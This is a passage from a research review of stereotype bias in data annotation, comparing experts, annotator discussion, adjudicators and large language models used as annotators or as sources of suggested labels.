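Waseem also reports that classifiers trained on the activists' labels did better than those trained on the other annotators' labels, with F1 scores of 91.2 and 83.9 using the best set of features for each. But each classifier was tested on labels from its own kind of annotator, and the activists' labels were easier to predict because the activists used "neither" more often. Simple baselines scored 77.8 and 70.8, so both classifiers beat their baselines by about 13 points.

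The results don't show that the activists were less biased. They may have recognised harmless uses of words that crowdworkers found offensive, or applied a narrower definition. Waseem gives no results by dialect or by the tweet author's race. Davidson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged black-aligned tweets for sexism about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

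Waseem warns that an earlier dataset may contain its authors' personal bias. The authors had labelled the tweets themselves, and a second person had reviewed only those marked as hate speech. Such a review can correct tweets wrongly marked as hate speech but cannot find hate speech that the authors missed.

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) show in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* that experts may rarely change the outcome of a majority vote. In a dataset of 20,000 posts with three annotators each, expert labels matched the majority vote 96.6% of the time on whether a post was sexist and 84.4% of the time on which of 11 kinds of sexism it contained. The first figure includes many posts on which all three annotators agreed. If the experts accepted every unanimous label, the published figures imply that annotators disagreed on about 18% of posts and that the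 experts sided with the majority on about four-fifths of those.

Pandya and colleagues also looked at the label that the fewest annotators chose for each post. Five subtle or especially harmful kinds of sexism, such as backhanded compliments and dehumanisation, made up 26.1% of these minority labels, compared with 10.9% of majority labels and 12.0% of expert labels. The researchers take this as a sign that annotators in the minority often notice something that others miss. This may be true of some posts, but uncommon labels will turn up more often among minority votes even when annotators choose them by mistake.

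To separate the two, an expert judged 100 disputed posts from another sexism dataset and found a defensible reason for the disagreement in 69. Pandya and colleagues warn that relying on an expert can turn that person's biases into the gold labels, a risk that also applies to their own check. Using several experts does not necessarily help, as the disagreement among intensive-care consultants showed.

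### Discussion between annotators

Discussion can expose an assumption if someone in the group has noticed it. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested this with 316 crowdworkers on two tasks. In one, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, with instructions not to fill in missing information.

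Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put the workers in groups of three in which one member had disagreed with the other two. Members used pseudonyms, gave reasons in a text chat and highlighted evidence. Finally, each chose a label privately or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers meant these rules to limit groupthink, the tendency to suppress doubts and go along with the group.

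Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. Some workers described the kind of correction that stereotyped labels need. One wrote that others had "pointed out things that some of us had assumed in the sentence".

Groups were also less likely to agree when their members had written similar amounts. When one member wrote more, that person may have been well informed and settled the dispute by explaining the answer, or the others may simply have given in. A bonus of $0.50 for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer may have encouraged people to give in.

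Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that deliberation can improve accuracy, in line with earlier research. They did not measure stereotyping. They also chose cases that workers disagreed on, so a group never discussed an assumption that all its members had made.

Other projects avoid forcing a consensus. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators reviewed the majority label for every recording and flagged any they disputed for a group discussion. The group could then choose "No consensus" if they still disagreed, or "Cannot say" if they agreed that the recording didn't contain enough information. Because this review included unanimous labels, annotators had a chance to notice a shared assumption, but recordings that nobody flagged kept the majority label.

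In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators first corrected their own mistakes after seeing one another's choices, then sorted the remaining disagreements into categories that included errors and differences in perspective. They did this partly by majority vote, so the majority helped decide whether a minority view counted as a mistake. The annotators in *Judgment Sieve* (2023) used their discussions to write new guidelines for later annotators, five for toxicity and six for word similarity. Others can then criticise the group's reasoning, but an assumption the group shares could become a written rule.

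None of these projects reports whether stereotyped labels became more or less common after discussion. An experiment with photo descriptions suggests that seeing other people's answers can make such labels more common. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) analysed 1,260 descriptions in which white American crowdworkers described photos of Black and white men and women working as bartenders, firefighters or police officers. Some workers also saw the same three "popular tags" ("smile", "strong" and "clever") with every photo.

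Without the tags, workers used significantly more subjective words for white bartenders than for Black ones, and no other difference was significant. With the tags, they also used more for male than for female bartenders and firefighters, and white male workers used more for white men than for anyone else. Psychologists associate subjective words with descriptions of people who fit the writer's expectations. The evidence that the tags caused the change is incomplete, because Otterbacher tested each condition separately and did not test the difference between them.

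### Deference and adjudicators who share the assumption

Annotators may defer to a colleague with more authority even when their own evidence is better. If five annotators are each wrong 20% of the time and four of them always follow the most senior, all five will agree, but the majority label will be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 5.8% if they had labelled independently. Annotators can also defer before any discussion. For example, residents who know which senior surgeon will settle their disputes may label the notes as they expect that surgeon would.

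The Delphi method, a procedure for collecting expert judgements that Schaekermann and colleagues drew on, reduces this pressure. Participants remain anonymous and never interact directly, and a facilitator passes on their estimates and reasons between rounds. An annotation project could similarly hide names and job titles, and ask junior members for their reasons first. It should also keep the original labels, so that researchers can check whether annotators who change their labels usually move towards the senior person's answer.

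An adjudicator can help only by being less prone to the assumption than the annotators. Suppose a stereotype makes each of five annotators wrong 60% of the time on certain sentences, and an adjudicator decides every case that isn't unanimous. All five annotators are wrong on 7.8% of these sentences, and the adjudicator sees 91.2%. If the adjudicator is also wrong 60% of the time, 62% of the final labels will be wrong, only slightly fewer than with a majority vote. If the adjudicator is wrong 10% of the time, this falls to 17%.

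When the stereotype is stronger, the choice of adjudicator hardly matters. If each annotator is wrong 95% of the time, all five make the same mistake on 77% of the sentences, and those sentences never reach the adjudicator. Projects should therefore also send adjudicators a random sample of unanimous items, without the annotators' labels. Some of these items should have known answers that contradict the stereotype or don't support it, to test whether the adjudicator shares the assumption.

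## Language models as assistants and replacements for annotators

Many projects now use a large language model to label texts in place of annotators, or ask annotators to review a model's suggested labels. A model can label a whole collection quickly, follows the wording of a definition more literally than people do, and in Li and colleagues' study found more of the emotions that writers reported. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they can learn people's stereotypes. If a project relies on a single model, its assumptions affect every label, with no other annotator to disagree.

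### Changing a name, a dialect or a gender

Cue-change experiments are cheap to run on models, and several from 2026 cover fairly recent ones. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) put yes-or-no questions about short texts to 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all now have successors.

In the first experiment, only the described person's first name changed, and the gaps were mostly small. On average, the models labelled people with Black names self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often than people with White names, and aggressive 1.2 points more often. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group showed a significant difference, but the differences tended to be in the same direction across models. For example, 18 of the 19 models labelled people with Black names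 aggressive more often. All 19 also rated these people more hireable, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg thinks developers may have overcorrected for a well-known form of discrimination.

In the second experiment, the same content appeared in standard American English and in African American English (AAE), and the gaps were far larger:

| Label | Difference for the AAE version (percentage points) | Models with a difference in this direction |
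|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The gap in the first row is the easiest to excuse, since a reader can find "ain't" informal without thinking less of the writer. The gaps for intelligence and toxicity are harder to justify when both texts in a pair have the same content. The experiment used only 35 pairs of purpose-written texts, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary messages with fewer dialect features.

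Gender cues can also change labels, sometimes in women's favour. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the writer's and the other person's gender. GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then decided whether the writer was to blame. In one post, the writer had refused to move near a partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models blamed a male writer when the partner was his girlfriend, but not when the partner was his boyfriend.

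Changing one person's gender altered between 5% and 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. For GPT-5 mini, 3,502 of these changes favoured women and 1,326 favoured men. The gender of the person affected mattered most, and the odds of blame were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when that person was a woman. The models rarely blamed anyone, so the net shift towards women was only 1.7% to 5.2% of all comparisons. Attitudes to same-sex couples do not explain the effect, because it was about the same for male and female writers.

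A model can change its label after a gender swap for reasons unrelated to gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9% of medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. A count of changed labels is therefore weak evidence of bias unless researchers also measure how often harmless edits change the labels.

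In *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026), six models judged whether 8,243 political statements were true. The male and female versions of each statement differed only in the speaker's job title, for example "Assemblyman" or "Assemblywoman". Between 6.5% and 23.6% of labels differed between the two versions, but the study had no paraphrases for comparison, so some of these differences may come from the change in wording rather than from gender. The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B called men's statements false slightly more often, while Phi-4 14B and Qwen 3 14B called women's statements false slightly more often. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant difference in either direction.

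Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a larger effect than paraphrasing had. If a model had given the two occupations equal probability, that would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few labels changed, because the models usually gave one occupation a much higher probability than the other. The same tendency would matter much more in texts that leave the occupation unclear.

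These experiments show that models react to such cues. But none of them had people label the same altered texts, so they don't show whether replacing annotators with a model would make labels more or less stereotyped.

### Agreement with demographic groups

Researchers have also studied whose labels a model's labels resemble. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models that newer ones have since replaced (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with individual annotators on four datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The estimated probability that a model would agree with one demographic group rather than another ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The favoured group varied: the models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness,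 but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, are less reassuring. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families, comparing the probabilities each model gave to the points on a five-point rating scale with the distribution of each group's ratings. The models' probabilities generally matched the ratings of White and college-educated annotators most closely. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings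 by one point.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found closer agreement with White annotators on Pei and Jurgens' offensiveness and politeness ratings. Brown and colleagues grouped all non-White annotators together, which could hide a gap specific to Black annotators. The gap that Occhipinti and colleagues report shrinks when they allow for the smaller number of Black annotators per text.

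Neither study tests for stereotypes. If every group of annotators holds a stereotype, a model that shares it will agree with all the groups equally, and a model that avoids it will disagree with them all equally. If only one group avoids the stereotype, a model that agrees most with that group has the better labels.

### Telling a model to play a role

Some projects try to make a model represent a group by telling it to answer as, say, a Black woman would. Giorgi and colleagues found that small models given such profiles did not reproduce annotators' differences over hate speech. Occhipinti and colleagues measured what role prompts do instead. The table shows results for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, for the models trained to follow instructions:

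| Group | Annotators' actual difference from the average rating | Change in the model's rating when told to play the role |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The prompt exaggerated a real difference by about half for Black annotators, and for women it produced a difference that hardly existed among the annotators. This is good evidence that the models applied a stereotype about who takes offence.

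Role prompts also made these models' ratings less similar to those of Black annotators, by 0.074 for offensiveness. That figure is a poorer measure of stereotyping because it depends on how a model rates comments without a role. If a model already rates comments as more offensive than the group does, raising its ratings by exactly the right amount will still take them further from the group's. Models without instruction training gave ratings slightly more similar to every group's when given a role, but people rarely use such models for annotation.

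Giving a model a more detailed demographic role doesn't reliably improve its agreement with annotators. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of up to nine characteristics on five small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B. For toxicity, the best prompts for four of the models used one to three characteristics. Mistral's agreement with annotators rose from a kappa of 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no role, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

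Short profiles score better partly because of how the researchers chose them. Eight characteristics form 28 pairs but only one complete set, so the best pair is more likely to have scored well by luck.

Giving a model a role can also bring stereotypes into its emotion labels. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), adding a gender to a national role made models predict anger and disgust more often for men, and sadness and fear more often for women.

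Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, suggest asking the model to estimate what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than asking it to answer as a woman. They compared the estimates with answers from at least 50 people per group on each of 120 comments. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

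That standard is easier to meet than it sounds. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average of four answers has 0.24 / 4 = 0.06. An estimate that is wrong by 24 percentage points has about the same squared error (0.24² ≈ 0.06). The method also worked less well for small or narrowly defined groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting how non-binary people's judgements of a comment would differ from men's.

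An accurate estimate of a group's opinion includes any stereotypes the group holds, so the method suits descriptive annotation better than questions about what a text establishes.

### Reviewing a model's suggestions

Many projects keep people involved by having them check a model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers chose from 20 labels for 200 quotes from New York community discussions about health and vaccination. A control group worked without help, while three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote in each condition.

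| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Workers agreed unanimously most often when the form already had the labels highlighted. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Workers who saw suggestions may have taken longer because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were, but the suggestions did not make the work faster. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when it was measured against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Both models are now outdated, but people may accept a newer model's suggestions just as readily.

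The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. The majority found four quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they had GPT-4's text suggestions.

The experiment had no independent standard for judging whether the assisted labels were worse. A worker choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. The experiment does show that a project can't use labels made with a model's help to measure that model's accuracy, and that high agreement among reviewers who saw the same suggestions is weak evidence that their labels are correct.

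Suggestions known to be wrong make a clearer test. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 annotators to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The annotators believed that the suggested figures came from AI, but the researchers had prepared them. After three opening tables, everyone checked seven more, four of which came with a wrong figure. This appears to be the same experiment as the one on corrections in Beck's thesis, so the two are not separate evidence.

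Half of the annotators, chosen at random, had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the analysis included annotators' characteristics. The extra work mainly changed which mistakes people made, although Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors. A bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong.

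Annotators' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographics did. Among the 1,230 annotators who had completed a survey a week earlier, the half more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign these attitudes at random, so the difference may reflect other traits of sceptical people, such as how carefully they check things.

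The kind of error affected how often annotators caught it far more than any of the experimental changes did. Annotators caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. If five people with these rates reviewed each item independently, the majority would miss about 4% of the misspelt figures and 82% of the errors that required the rules. A stereotyped label is more like an error that requires the rules, because "female" looks plausible for a nurse unless the reviewer remembers that the text has to establish the nurse's gender.

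### Who labels first

Of the three arrangements that projects can choose from, having a model suggest labels first is the best tested. Only Schroeder and colleagues' experiment included a group that labelled without suggestions, and neither experiment measured stereotyping. Beck and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a label creates no extra work for the person rejecting it.

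In the second arrangement, annotators answer first and then see the model's label, so the project keeps their independent answers. Duan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which workers revised their predictions of reoffending after seeing a statistical model's predictions, and found little benefit overall. But that model was designed to make one kind of error equally often for Black and white defendants, which a language model is not guaranteed to do.

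In the third arrangement, people and the model label the data separately, and their disagreements go to an adjudicator. Brown and colleagues and Occhipinti and colleagues also compared independent labels, but to evaluate models rather than to correct a dataset. The comparison can expose a stereotype only if the model doesn't share it. Suppose an annotator wrongly writes "female" for 60 of 100 nurses whose gender the text does not give. If the model independently makes the same mistake 80% of the time, it will disagree with only 12 of the 60 wrong labels, compared with 48 if it makes the mistake 20% of the time. A project should therefore run a cue-change test on the model before using it as a check.

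Projects can also use a sample of human labels to correct a model's results statistically. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does this for the average ratings of demographic groups and collects more human labels from the groups that the model represents worst. The correction brings the averages closer to each group's own answers, including any stereotypes in them. The sampling also gives more of the work to groups that are often already marginalised.
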